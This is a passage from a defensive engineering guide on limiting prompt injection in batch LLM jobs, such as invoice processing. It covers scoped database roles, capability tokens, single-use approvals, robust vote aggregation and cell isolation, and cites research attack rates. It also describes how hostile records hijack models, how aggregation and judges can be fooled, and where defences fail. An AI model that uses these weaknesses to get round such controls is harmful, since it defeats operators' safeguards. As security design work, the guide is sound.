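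Row-level security fills that gap. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the following commands limit a role called "invoice_writer" to one row and one field:

```
ALTER TABLE ledger ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_record ON ledger
  USING (record_id = current_setting('job.record_id')::int);

GRANT SELECT (record_id), UPDATE (account_code)
  ON ledger TO invoice_writer;
```

The first command turns the feature on. The second hides every row except the one whose number matches a setting called "job.record_id", which trusted code fills in before each update. The third lets the role change only the account code. The role also needs to read the record number, because the database uses it to find the row to change.

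Jobs commonly lose this protection in two ways. The first is by connecting through an exempt role, as in the Supabase case. PostgreSQL exempts administrators, any role with a special bypass permission and, unless the company changes the default, the table's owner. Many jobs connect as the owner because the same account created the table. The second is by letting a model write its own database commands. A hijacked model could set "job.record_id" to 4712 and then change row 4712, so the worker should run only fixed commands, with code filling in the values.

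Using separate identities for reading and writing also helps. The step that fetches an invoice needs only to read that file, and the step that records the result needs only to change one row in the ledger. In the Supabase demonstration, one identity could both read the secrets and write them where the attacker could see them. Splitting the identities helps only if separate processes hold them, because an attacker who controls a process with both credentials can use both.

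### Capability tokens

With row-level security, the database must identify the user and look up what they may do. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that contains its holder's permissions. Some kinds also allow attenuation, meaning the holder can narrow the token before passing it on, in a way the receiver can't reverse. A trusted program could then start with one token for the whole ledger and make 10,000 narrower ones without contacting a central server for each.

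#### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that works this way. The token uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

The service that issues the token has a secret root key K. It gives the token an identifier and computes the first signature:

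s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).

Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2).

The finished token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the last signature. In the paper's example, the first token gives access to everything in a storage service. One restriction limits the token to blocks 100 to 500, and another limits it to reading.

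Anyone who holds s₂ can add a third restriction by computing HMAC(s₂, restriction 3) and passing on the result in place of s₂. The receiver can't remove that restriction, because doing so would require s₂, and nobody can recover s₂ from the new signature. When someone uses the token, the service recomputes the chain from K. It accepts the request only if the result matches the token's signature and the request satisfies every restriction.

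Because every restriction on a token must hold, adding one never widens access. A worker whose token is restricted to "row = 4711" can add "row = 4712", but the resulting token works for no row. This protects other rows only if the worker can't get the wider token that the narrow one came from, for example by reading it from a file.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. Suppose the ledger should accept an invoice only after a duplicate-check service has cleared it. The program that makes the worker's macaroon chooses a new random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the restriction, one for the duplicate-check service and one for the ledger. If the invoice passes, the duplicate-check service uses its copy to sign a second macaroon, and the worker presents both macaroons to the ledger. The ledger can verify the second one with its own copy of the key, so it doesn't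 need to contact the duplicate-check service.

The main weakness of macaroons is that a service needs the root key, K, to verify them, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with any permissions. If the ledger, the payment system and the supplier database all verify the same tokens, they all hold K, so an attacker who breaks into one can forge tokens for the other two.

#### Biscuit

Biscuit, an open token format, avoids this by using key pairs. A private key signs a token and the matching public key checks the signature, so a service that only verifies tokens never holds a key that could create one.

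A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The issuer signs the first block, which lists the holder's rights, and later blocks can only restrict those rights. Each block includes the public key of a new key pair, and the holder receives the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a block with the new restriction and another new public key, signs it with the private key it received, and destroys that private key. Removing or changing a block breaks the signatures. The holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks.

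Public-key signatures take more computing than HMACs. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a signature took 458 with RSA, an older public-key method. Newer methods are much faster than RSA, so for a batch job the choice depends mostly on how many services have to verify the tokens. Biscuit is safer if several systems check them, but if only one program does and it can already change the whole ledger, giving it the root key adds little risk.

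### Tokens designed for AI agents

*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which adds agent identities and a record of who delegated what to whom. It has two token formats. The compact format is an ordinary signed token, which its holder can't narrow. The chained format uses Biscuit, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. Verifying a compact token takes 0.049 milliseconds in Rust, and verifying a chained token with five delegations takes less than one millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2.75 seconds.

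The protocol rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, but the number makes the test sound broader than it was. Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each:

- using a tool that the token didn't cover
- delegating more times than the token allowed
- using an expired token
- checking a token against the wrong key
- leaving the purpose of a delegation blank
- altering a token

The checks are ordinary code that should give the same answer each time, so the result is closer to six passed tests than to 600. An ordinary signed token also stopped four of the six. It missed the excess delegation and the blank purpose, and an attacker can get past the check for a blank purpose by writing a false one.

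None of the attacks involved a hostile record, so the test doesn't show what happens when an injection causes a model to misuse a valid token. Prakash says that the protocol doesn't protect against misuse within a token's permissions, and that a thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires.

The spending limit in each token applies to that token alone, and the protocol doesn't add up spending across tokens. This matters more in batch work. If each of 10,000 tokens allows an entry of up to $50,000, together they allow $500 million. A company that wants a limit for the whole run has to keep a running total elsewhere.

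Google DeepMind proposed something similar in February. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a framework for how people and agents hand over tasks and authority. It includes Delegation Capability Tokens, which build on macaroons. Prakash points out that DeepMind published no protocol or working version, so there are no test results to compare. The framework also calls for stricter controls on actions that are hard to reverse, such as a financial trade, than on actions such as drafting an email. On that principle, a token for a ledger entry in the invoice job should never also permit the payment.

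### Approvals that work once

A token with narrow permissions may still let someone repeat an action many times or alter it after a check has approved it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tested one-shot approvals that prevent both. When the system approves a file of commands, it records a digest, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. The program that runs the file computes the digest again and refuses to run it if the digest has changed. The approval expires after one use.

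Across the whole system, attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%. Most of that drop came from other parts of the design.

| Configuration | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Rules that check the command text | 43.6% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% |
| Full system with a check of the exact contents | 30.8% |
| The same system with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

These attacks disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual way. They didn't alter an approved file, so checking the contents made no difference. In a separate set of 31 attacks that changed an action after approval or misused the approval itself, checking the exact contents raised the share of altered actions blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reuses blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

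The final system also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), all because the approval rules allowed work in more folders than the sandbox did. The approval rules alone refused none. An invoice job could have the same problem if its tokens allowed an update that the database's row-level rules blocked. Running a few hundred legitimate invoices from last month through the job would reveal such a mismatch before it stopped real work.

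Single use is hard to enforce because the system has to keep a record of which approvals it has used. In Jing's first version, two programs writing to the log at once lost 9.66% of its entries, and eight lost 31.32%. A lost entry could make a used approval look new. Jing fixed this by letting only one program write at a time. A batch job with many parallel workers needs the same protection, which a database can provide by rejecting duplicate token identifiers.

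The same binding could make the invoice tokens stricter. If the controller makes the token after checking the model's answer, it can include the exact value in the token, such as "account code = 6200". A faulty program between the check and the ledger then can't substitute another code.

### Ending access when the task ends

An expiry time is a guess about how long a task will take. If a worker finishes in two seconds but its credential lasts ten minutes, the credential stays usable for almost ten minutes after the work is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws access as soon as the part of the task that needed it is finished.

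In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry it over to a second. It starts with access to the first file only. When it asks for the second, PORTICO checks the request against rules the operator wrote beforehand and issues a handle, a temporary reference that lets the agent read or edit that file. Once the relevant test passes, PORTICO cancels the handle.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The two versions completed the same tasks and made the same decisions up to the point of withdrawal. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of writing to files with old handles, none of six forbidden writes succeeded under PORTICO, and all six succeeded without withdrawal. These differences follow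 almost directly from the design, so the more useful finding is that withdrawing access didn't prevent any legitimate work in the small number of tasks tested.

PORTICO ends access in response to an event that the model can't fake, such as a test that PORTICO itself started. A statement from the model that the task is finished has no effect. In the invoice job, the equivalent signal is the database's confirmation that it has saved the row. When many workers run at once, a request may pass the permission check just before access ends and reach the ledger just after. The program that performs the update should therefore check the token again immediately before writing, or do the check and the update as one operation.

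Sometimes the company needs to end access for a whole run, for example when it discovers a hostile invoice halfway through. If each run has its own root key, deleting that key immediately invalidates every macaroon from the run.

### A token for invoice 4711

The invoice job can combine these methods. A small issuing service holds the root key and makes one token for each record in the job's queue. To record a result, a worker sends the record's token to a gateway, a short program in front of the ledger that verifies tokens and performs the updates. The issuing service must be separate from the worker, because a worker that can make its own tokens is no more limited than before.

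The token below lets a worker set the account code for invoice 4711. A token for the whole result would list all five fields.

```
identifier: run 2026-11, record 4711, token 8f3c
operation = update
row = ledger/4711
field = account_code
time < 14:10
uses = 1
signature: (the last HMAC in the chain)
```

The number 4711 is the record's position in the job. Using the invoice number printed on the document would be unsafe, because a supplier could print a competitor's number and receive a token for the wrong row.

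The service issues this token at 14:00, after the model's answer has passed its checks, so no credential for the row exists while the model is reading the invoice. If the service issued all the tokens at the start of the job, about half would expire before the job reached them, because each token lasts ten minutes and 10,000 records take about 20 minutes at the speed Teads measured for single calls.

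| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the account code in row 4711 at 14:03 | Accepted | It satisfies every restriction |
| Send the same request again at 14:04 | Refused | The token has been used |
| Set the account code in row 4712 | Refused | Wrong row |
| Change the amount in row 4711 | Refused | Wrong field |
| Read row 4711 | Refused | Wrong operation |
| Use the token for the first time at 14:12 | Refused | The token has expired |
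| Edit the token to say row 4712 | Refused | The signature no longer matches |
| Set a false but valid account code in row 4711 | Accepted | The restrictions don't cover the value |

The gateway has to mark the token as used and update the row in a single database transaction, which makes both changes or neither. Otherwise two copies of the request could arrive together and both pass the check. If the update succeeds but the network loses the confirmation, an honest worker will retry with a used token. The gateway can handle this by storing the result with the token's identifier and returning it when it receives an identical request.

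The gateway still needs access to the whole ledger. If it copies the row number from the verified token into "job.record_id" before each update, row-level security can prevent a mistake in a later command from affecting another row.

#### What the tokens cost

The tokens add very little to the cost of the job. A macaroon with an identifier and five restrictions takes six HMACs to create and six to verify. At 2.8 microseconds each, the total for 10,000 records is

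10,000 × 12 × 2.8 microseconds ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The Agent Identity Protocol gives similar figures. Its compact tokens are 356 bytes and take 0.018 milliseconds to create and 0.049 to verify in Rust, so 10,000 records would need 3.56 megabytes and 0.67 seconds. Chained tokens with one delegation are 940 bytes and take 0.292 milliseconds to verify, or 9.4 megabytes and 2.9 seconds for 10,000 records. A token that also named a row and a field would be slightly larger.

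These totals leave out network time and the time the database takes to store 10,000 identifiers, but they are tiny compared with 20 minutes of model calls. Most of the burden is the engineering work of writing the gateway, protecting the keys and finding every other credential that can change the ledger.

### Where narrow credentials stop helping

Narrow credentials confine an error to one row, but they can't detect it. In the last request in the table, a hostile invoice makes the model return the wrong account code. The gateway records the false code because the request has a valid token for its own row. Narrow credentials also don't protect data already in a model's prompt.

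A more serious mistake is to let a model decide which tokens to create. If the controller requests a token for whatever row number appears in the model's answer, the hostile invoice can make the model return 4712, and the issuing service will produce a valid token for another supplier's row. This makes the controller a confused deputy, as the shared service account was.

To find the real authority of a step, a reviewer has to count every token that the step can obtain as well as the one it holds. If T is the set of tokens it can obtain and A(t) is the set of actions that token t allows, the step can perform every action in

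⋃ A(t), for all t in T.

If a service issues a token for any row on request, the model can access the whole ledger one row at a time. The issuing service in the example prevents this by taking the row number from the job's queue and issuing one token per record. Some jobs do need a model to ask for further access, and Santos-Grueiro's design allows this more safely. The model can ask PORTICO to apply a rule the operator has already written, but it can't create a new rule, and its stated reason for the request doesn't affect the decision.

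The old service account also has to lose its access once the tokens work. Otherwise an attacker who finds a forgotten ledger password can bypass the gateway and every restriction it enforces, just as a stolen token bypassed Cline's release approvals.

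## Combining results so that no record has unlimited weight

Narrow credentials limit the hostile invoice to changing its own row, but the reduce step then combines that row with the other 9,999. Separate map calls don't protect the result if a single model call later reads all their outputs, because the outputs then share a prompt, as the invoices would have without separate calls.

An output can do harm without containing an instruction. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question, and a model reads them together before answering. For *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) altered facts in some of the passages that a small Llama model used to check claims. The share of cases in which the model was fooled rose from 0.4% with no altered passage to 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. An output contract keeps instructions out of the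 reduce step but lets false values in, so the company also has to limit how much each value counts.

### How far one record can move a result

The limit on one record's influence depends on how the job combines its results. The table covers a case where each amount lies between $0 and $50,000 and one record out of 10,000 changes.

| Reduce step | Example | Most that one record can change |
|---|---|---|
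| Count | Invoices that need review | 1 |
| Sum | Total owed | $50,000 |
| Mean | Average amount | $5 |
| Vote | Most common complaint | 2 votes off the lead |
| Ranking by separate scores | Shortlist of applicants | Its own place, and every other record's by one |
| Prose summary of free text | Digest of complaints | No fixed limit |

If every amount lies between 0 and C, replacing one amount changes the sum by at most C and the mean of n amounts by at most C/n. With C = $50,000 and n = 10,000, one hostile invoice can move the mean by at most $5, and m of them can move it by at most 5m dollars. If the amounts had no limit, the effect of one invoice would be unbounded. A single false entry of $1 billion would raise the mean by $100,000.

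One way to impose the limit is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Clipping also changes accurate records, so with a $50,000 limit, an $80,000 invoice counts as $50,000. That may be acceptable when estimating the typical invoice, but it would make the total owed $30,000 too low. For the total, code should send any invoice above the limit to a person and add the amount they confirm.

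In a vote, changing one record can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, so m changed records narrow the lead by at most 2m. Suppose 420 support tickets complain mainly about delivery and 380 about billing. The lead is 40, so delivery still wins if an attacker changes 19 of those tickets, but changing 20 could produce a tie. An attacker who can only add tickets narrows the lead by at most one vote per ticket and needs 40 for a tie.

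### Mean, trimmed mean and median

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest values before averaging the rest. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values. The table uses ten invoices, for $900, $950, $980, $1,000, $1,010, $1,020, $1,040, $1,050, $1,080 and $1,100. It shows the effect of changing the $1,000 invoice to a false $50,000, and then changing the $980 one as well. The trimmed mean here drops one value at each end.

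| Hostile invoices | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,013 | $1,016 | $1,015 |
| 1 | $5,913 | $1,029 | $1,030 |
| 2 | $10,815 | $7,156 | $1,045 |

The trimmed mean works until the hostile values outnumber the values it drops at each end, and the median works until half the values are hostile. Changing m values moves the median by at most m places in the sorted list, which changes it only slightly when the values near the middle are close together. But if half the invoices are for about $100 and half for about $10,000, a few hostile ones can move the median from one group to the other.

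Neither measure can replace the total. A company usually has many small invoices and a few large ones, so multiplying the median amount by 10,000 would understate what it owes. Medians suit results that all estimate the same thing, such as the review scores in Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent.

### RobustRAG

Averages and votes work for numbers and fixed categories. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, extended the idea to written answers with a method called RobustRAG, which isolates the passages and then aggregates the answers:

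1. Code divides the passages into disjoint groups, so that each passage is in only one. By default a group holds a single passage.
2. A separate model call answers the question from each group, or replies "I don't know".
3. Code combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each one.

Larger groups give each call more information, but one hostile passage spoils a larger share of the answers. The method becomes ordinary RAG when all the passages are in one group.

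There are two ways to do the third step. In the first, code extracts keywords from each answer and counts each word once per answer, so repeating a word doesn't help the attacker. Words whose counts reach a threshold go to a model, which writes the final answer from them without seeing any passage. In the second, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each possible next token, code adds the probabilities from the separate calls. A probability can't exceed 1, so one hostile passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker can't influence.

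#### How the certificate works

A certificate is a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever the attacker writes in up to m passages. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question, the researchers count only the votes from honest passages. If the winner leads by more than m, the hostile passages can't change the result. The operator of a live job can't tell which votes are honest, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2m among all the votes.

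In the short-answer tests, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of those answers to pass. With one hostile passage, a word in two or more honest answers always passes. A word in exactly one honest answer passes only if the attacker repeats it, and a word in no honest answer never passes. The certification program tries every combination of the words that the attacker controls, has the model write an answer for each combination, and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such words, the program counts the question as uncertified.

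For next-token probabilities, the program checks at every step how far the top token leads. In short answers, the token stays first if it leads by more than m. In longer answers, a smaller lead may let the attacker choose between the top token and the token the model would write without passages. The program follows both branches and stops without a certificate if the attacker could insert any other token.

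On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG with keywords answered 71% correctly without an attack and had certificates for 38% against one bad passage in ten. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. These figures come from 100 questions and a small model, Mistral 7B. The other 33% that RobustRAG answered correctly lack a guarantee, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily succeed on them. When Xiang and colleagues ran a prompt injection attack, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly and ordinary RAG answered 5%.

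Multiple-choice questions from the same source did much better, with 81% correct and 71% certified. A batch job that can turn its question into a choice from a fixed list therefore gets a stronger guarantee and simpler code. When half the passages were corrupted, no answers were certified.

### Newer versions of the method

Counting keywords discards much of what a long answer contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but combines them differently. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and code finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, the code picks the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

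When the only injected document ranked first of ten, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 77% to 49% with ordinary RAG, but only from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. On a biography-writing task with no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61.2. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker makes few enough errors.

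It also assumes that a hostile document will produce a contradictory answer. An attacker could try to write a document that yields the ordinary answer when the model reads it alone but contains an instruction that takes effect only alongside other documents. Such a document could pass the check and reach the final prompt. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness. It also gets one answer per document, then weighs agreement against contradiction to divide the documents into reliable and unreliable. It solves that division exactly, but the final model still reads all the passing documents together.

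*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It forms many small subsets of the texts and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. This works if most subsets contain no poisoned text. With two poisoned texts out of ten, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are, so pairs meet the condition and groups of three do not. On one dataset with 20% of the texts poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. The paper proves a limit on how far poisoned texts can move the combined embedding, but this does not guarantee a correct answer. Tan and colleagues designed the method mainly to counter false statements, not prompt injection.

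All these methods are designed to find one answer that many records support. They suit questions such as whether customers find a product reliable, where each review is evidence about the same thing. They can't check the amount on invoice 17, because no other invoice contains it.

The answers also have to come from separate prompts. *SecInfer* (2025) found that taking the most frequent of several answers to one contaminated prompt had limited effect against prompt injection.

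### When identical wrong answers win the vote

Even with separate inputs, a vote can fail because of how code counts the answers. Suppose two of five calls read a hostile record and both answer "The limit is $50,000". The other three say they don't know, each in different words. If the code counts identical strings, the false answer wins with two votes, since each of the other answers gets only one.

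Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the consistent minority effect. Sharma tested an agent that answers questions about a fictional company's policies from a store of saved entries. An attacker with an ordinary account added one false policy to ten genuine ones. For each question, the system drew five entries at random, answered from them, and repeated this until it had five answers. Sharma chose the winner in two ways. The first was to count identical strings. The second was to have a judge model label each answer correct, malicious or neither, and count the labels.

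In a single run on the same answers to 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 questions (93.3%) with strings and 2 (13.3%) with labels. Over 30 repetitions, the rate with labels was 37.8%. Sharma didn't repeat the test with strings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but 37.8% is a much better estimate of the remaining risk than 13.3%.

The judge is the weak part of this remedy. If it can already identify the correct answer, there is little need for a vote. Its input also includes text that the attacker influenced, and Sharma leaves its resistance to answers written to deceive it for future work. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks on models acting as judges succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. A committee of seven different models cut that to 19.3% for the most vulnerable judge, but it sets no limit on what an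 attacker can achieve.

The invoice job can do without the judge because each map call returns one of 40 account codes. Matching answers are identical strings, so a program can count them directly. The allowed values should also include "don't know", or the uncompromised calls that found nothing will split their votes again.

### Tasks that have to compare records

Some tasks depend on how records relate to each other, so the job can't process each one alone. When scores from separate calls aren't precise enough to rank applicants, a model can compare two CVs at a time, with a fresh call for each pair. In a full round, the model compares every CV with every other once, and a CV earns a point for each win. A hostile CV is compared with each other CV only once, so it changes that CV's score by at most one point. It can take a point from one honest CV and give a point to another, which changes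 the gap between their scores by at most two points. The hostile CV's own score has no useful limit, because it may win every comparison.

Comparing every pair of n records takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 49,995,000 for 10,000 records and 4,950 for a shortlist of 100. With 500 tokens per record, 2,000 tokens of cached instructions and the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, the input would cost about $420,000 for the full list and $42 for the shortlist. Comparing each pair in both orders, with half a point for each win, doubles the cost but reduces the advantage a record can get from being shown first or second.

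The company can choose the shortlist from separate scores, as in the map-reduce design, so that a hostile CV displaces at most one other applicant.

One prompt that ranks the whole list costs far less but loses these limits. A hostile CV can include instructions for the entire order, including the places of applicants it would not have been paired with in two-way comparisons. Shen and colleagues' tests of ordinary RAG give some idea of the risk, although they involved question answering rather than ranking. One injected document in ten cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 64% to 49% when it came first and to 12% when it came last.

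#### Finding duplicates

The job's existing duplicate check finds most repeated invoices. If a model has to judge some of the others, comparing only invoices from the same verified supplier reduces the cost and the risk. In the earlier example of 2,500 suppliers, 500 sent 16 invoices each, so the model would have 60,000 pairs to compare instead of about 50 million.

Grouping duplicates through chains of matches can give one record a lot of weight again. If invoice A matches B and B matches C, many programs put all three in one group, even if A and C don't match. A hostile invoice that resembles two unrelated invoices can then join them, and a chain of such matches can merge large groups. Code should treat two invoices as duplicates only if they match each other directly.

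#### Fraud patterns

Signs of fraud often appear only across records, such as several suppliers sharing a bank account or many invoices just below an approval limit. Code can count these from checked fields, so a model doesn't have to read the invoices together, and each invoice adds at most one to a count.

The choice of average matters because an attacker may want to change what looks normal. Suppose the company reviews any invoice above three times a supplier's average. In the earlier table, one false invoice for $50,000 raises the mean to $5,913, so later invoices of up to $17,739 would escape review. If the company used the median instead, the limit would be $3,090.

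### Where the limits fail

#### Coordinated records

Every bound above grows with the number of hostile records. If one invoice can add at most $50,000 to a total, twenty can add up to $1 million. In Sharma's test, adding three false entries to the ten genuine ones raised the attack's success rate to 92.7%.

A larger pool of honest entries helps if the attacker's share stays small. When the system drew from 20 entries, one of them hostile, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The theoretical maximum is 10.4%, since each draw of five entries includes the hostile one with probability 5/20, and at least three of the five draws must include it to win a majority. The maximum rises to 40.2% with two hostile entries in the pool and 68.4% with three. To keep it at or below 10%, the pool needs 21 entries for one hostile entry, 39 for two and 57 for three.

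The company therefore has to limit how many records an attacker can supply. Sharma suggests a quota for each user. The invoice job can give each verified supplier one vote, however many invoices that supplier sends, and can check the supplier's combined total against its purchase orders. This works less well for CVs, because applying under many names is far easier than passing the company's supplier checks several times.

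#### Rare categories

A bound that is small over 10,000 invoices can be large for a category with only a few. If four honest invoices for $1,000 each share an account code, one false invoice for $50,000 raises the category's average to $10,800. To keep one invoice's effect on a mean below $100, the category needs more than 500 invoices.

Votes have the same problem. If only five passages produce an answer, RobustRAG's keyword threshold drops from two to one, and a word that appears only in the hostile answer meets it. The company can merge rare categories, but that may hide what the finance department wants to know, so it is often better to show a person the individual records.

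#### Prose summaries

A number can be clipped to limit its influence on a total, but a prose summary has no natural equivalent, since one sentence can reverse the meaning of everything before it. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested models that summarised the consensus among three to six written opinions on a public policy. He replaced one opinion with an injected instruction and checked whether the summary's position changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, it changed in 57.9% of cases. Across the models tested, closely divided groups were the most vulnerable.

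He then added three defences to the Llama model, one after another.

| Defences | Summaries whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Injection detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| The same, with training to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector removed over 99% of the injected texts, yet the rate fell by only about ten percentage points. Much of the remaining error probably came from the model counting the honest opinions poorly, which is a reason to count them in code instead. In cases without an attack, the full set of defences also changed the summary's position about 15% of the time.

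These groups were very small, so one hostile text made up a much larger share than it would in most batch jobs. But a larger batch doesn't guarantee safety when a model reads every text, because an instruction can work even if most of the records don't contain it. Keeping only points that many records share would again limit each record's influence, but it would also drop the single report of a dangerous fault that a reader may need most. Xiang and colleagues list better summarisation as one of the open problems.

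### The finance summary

The redesigned invoice job already gives the summarising model only totals. The company can extend the summary without losing that protection if code calculates every item.

| Item | Method | Most that one hostile invoice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Total owed | Sum, with a person confirming amounts above $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total for each account code | Sum | $50,000 in each of two codes |
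| Typical amount for each code | Median, if the code has at least 100 invoices | One place in the sorted list |
| Invoices sent for review | Count | 1 |
| Most common reason for review | One vote per supplier, from a fixed list of failed checks | 2 votes off the lead |

A false account code lowers one total and raises another, so it can change the gap between two codes by $100,000, enough to change which one the summary lists as the largest expense. A script can test for this by leaving out one supplier at a time and ranking the totals again. If a different account code then ranks first, the summary should state that the result depends on a single supplier and refer the reader to that supplier's invoices.

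The model then turns these figures into sentences, and code checks that every number in the draft matches the table. The finance department may also want to know why a cost rose, which the figures don't show. Having a model read the suppliers' explanations would bring free text back into the summary, but a person can read the few invoices that account for most of the increase.

The company should also decide how many hostile invoices a decision has to withstand. Suppose a program releases money when the total owed is below $10 million, and the company wants to allow for five hostile invoices. Together they could understate the total by up to $250,000, so the program should release the money automatically only if the total is below $9.75 million. A person should check any total from $9.75 million to $10 million.

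## Dividing workers, storage, caches and the model server

The limits on each record's weight assume that the pipeline's own software works properly. But a program opens each invoice attachment and extracts its text before the model reads it, and a hostile file that exploits a bug in that program could run the attacker's code on the worker. The worker may hold other invoices, a cache and a connection to the ledger. Dividing the infrastructure limits how many other records such an attack can affect.

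### Cells

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is an independent copy of a job's workers and storage. A simple router uses a partition key, such as a customer number, to send each request to its cell, and a control plane creates and removes cells. Cells don't necessarily require more machines, because a job that uses 30 can divide them among its cells.

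If k cells hold equal numbers of records and share nothing, an attacker who takes over one cell can affect 1/k of the records. With 10,000 invoices in 20 cells, that is 500 invoices, including the hostile one.

Unequal cells give weaker protection. Suppose cell i holds a fraction sᵢ of the records. A randomly placed hostile record lands in cell i with probability sᵢ and then exposes a fraction sᵢ, so the expected share exposed is

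s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

The expected share is lowest, at 1/k for k cells, when all the cells are the same size. Ten equal cells give 10%. If one cell holds 55% of the records and the other nine hold 5% each, the expected share rises to 33%.

Protection also weakens as the number of attackers grows. If m attackers land in random cells and each takes over its own, the expected share exposed is

1 − (1 − 1/k)^m.

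With 20 cells, one attacker exposes 5% of the records, five expose 23% and twenty expose 64%. Cells therefore work well against a rare attack but poorly against one that many senders use at once.

#### Choosing the partition key

AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) recommends a key that minimizes interactions between cells. For the invoice job, that key is the supplier, because the duplicate check only compares invoices from the same supplier. Assigning each invoice at random would spread a supplier with 16 invoices across an average of 56% of the 20 cells, instead of one cell.

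A bookkeeping firm that processes invoices for many companies should divide by customer first, since its worst failure would be to show one customer's records to another. It can then divide each customer's invoices by supplier.

Dividing records by sensitivity as well can be useful. The company could keep invoices from law firms and medical providers away from those of new suppliers, which it knows least about. But this puts the most valuable records together, so a hostile law firm would have more to steal.

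Code should take the supplier's identity from a verified account, not from the invoice, as it should when grouping records in a prompt. An attacker who opens 20 accounts could still get into many cells. The company can prevent this by placing all new suppliers in the same few cells for their first year.

#### Shared parts that defeat the division

AWS's *Cell design* warns that dependencies between cells can quickly cancel the benefits of using cells. It advises against shared databases, shared storage and calls between cells, and encourages a separate cloud account for each cell.

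The invoice job's cells must share the ledger because the finance department needs one set of totals, but each cell can have a database role that covers only its own suppliers' rows. The reduce step can read results from every cell, but no cell should be able to read from the reduce step or from another cell.

Administrative tools are easier to overlook. Many companies run their workers on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* states that customers with access to a Kubernetes cluster's control interface must not share that cluster. The same applies to cells if a worker can use that interface, because an attacker on that worker may be able to change other cells.

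Retries can also carry an attack across cells. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* describes a "poison request" that crashes one server after another because the caller keeps retrying it on others. If an invoice crashes a worker, the job should retry it once in the same cell and then send it to a person.

### Why shuffle sharding protects service but not data

AWS uses a more elaborate division, called shuffle sharding, in Route 53, its service for directing internet traffic to the right servers. Shuffle sharding is meant to keep a flood of traffic aimed at one customer from cutting off the others. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with an example of eight workers, with two assigned to each customer.

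With fixed shards, the eight workers form four pairs, and each pair serves a quarter of the customers. If one customer's requests disable both of its workers, 25% of customers lose service. Shuffle sharding lets pairs overlap, so one customer may use workers 1 and 4 while another uses 1 and 8. Eight workers can form 28 different pairs, so only one pair in 28 loses both its workers. Customers who share one worker with the attacker can retry on their other worker. (AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* gives 56 pairs because it counts each pair in both orders.)

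This works because the customer's software tries again when a failed worker gives no answer. A compromised worker can return a false answer that looks normal, and a retry can't recover stolen data. The reach of theft or tampering therefore depends on how many customers share at least one worker with the attacker. Of the 28 possible pairs of workers, 15 use only the six workers not assigned to the attacker. The other 13, or 46%, include at least one compromised worker.

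If the attacker takes over only one worker, 7 of the 28 pairs (25%) include it, the same share as with fixed shards. But an attacker who can send repeated requests will probably reach both workers in their assigned pair.

For W workers and s workers per customer, fixed shards expose a fraction s/W of customers. Shuffle sharding exposes

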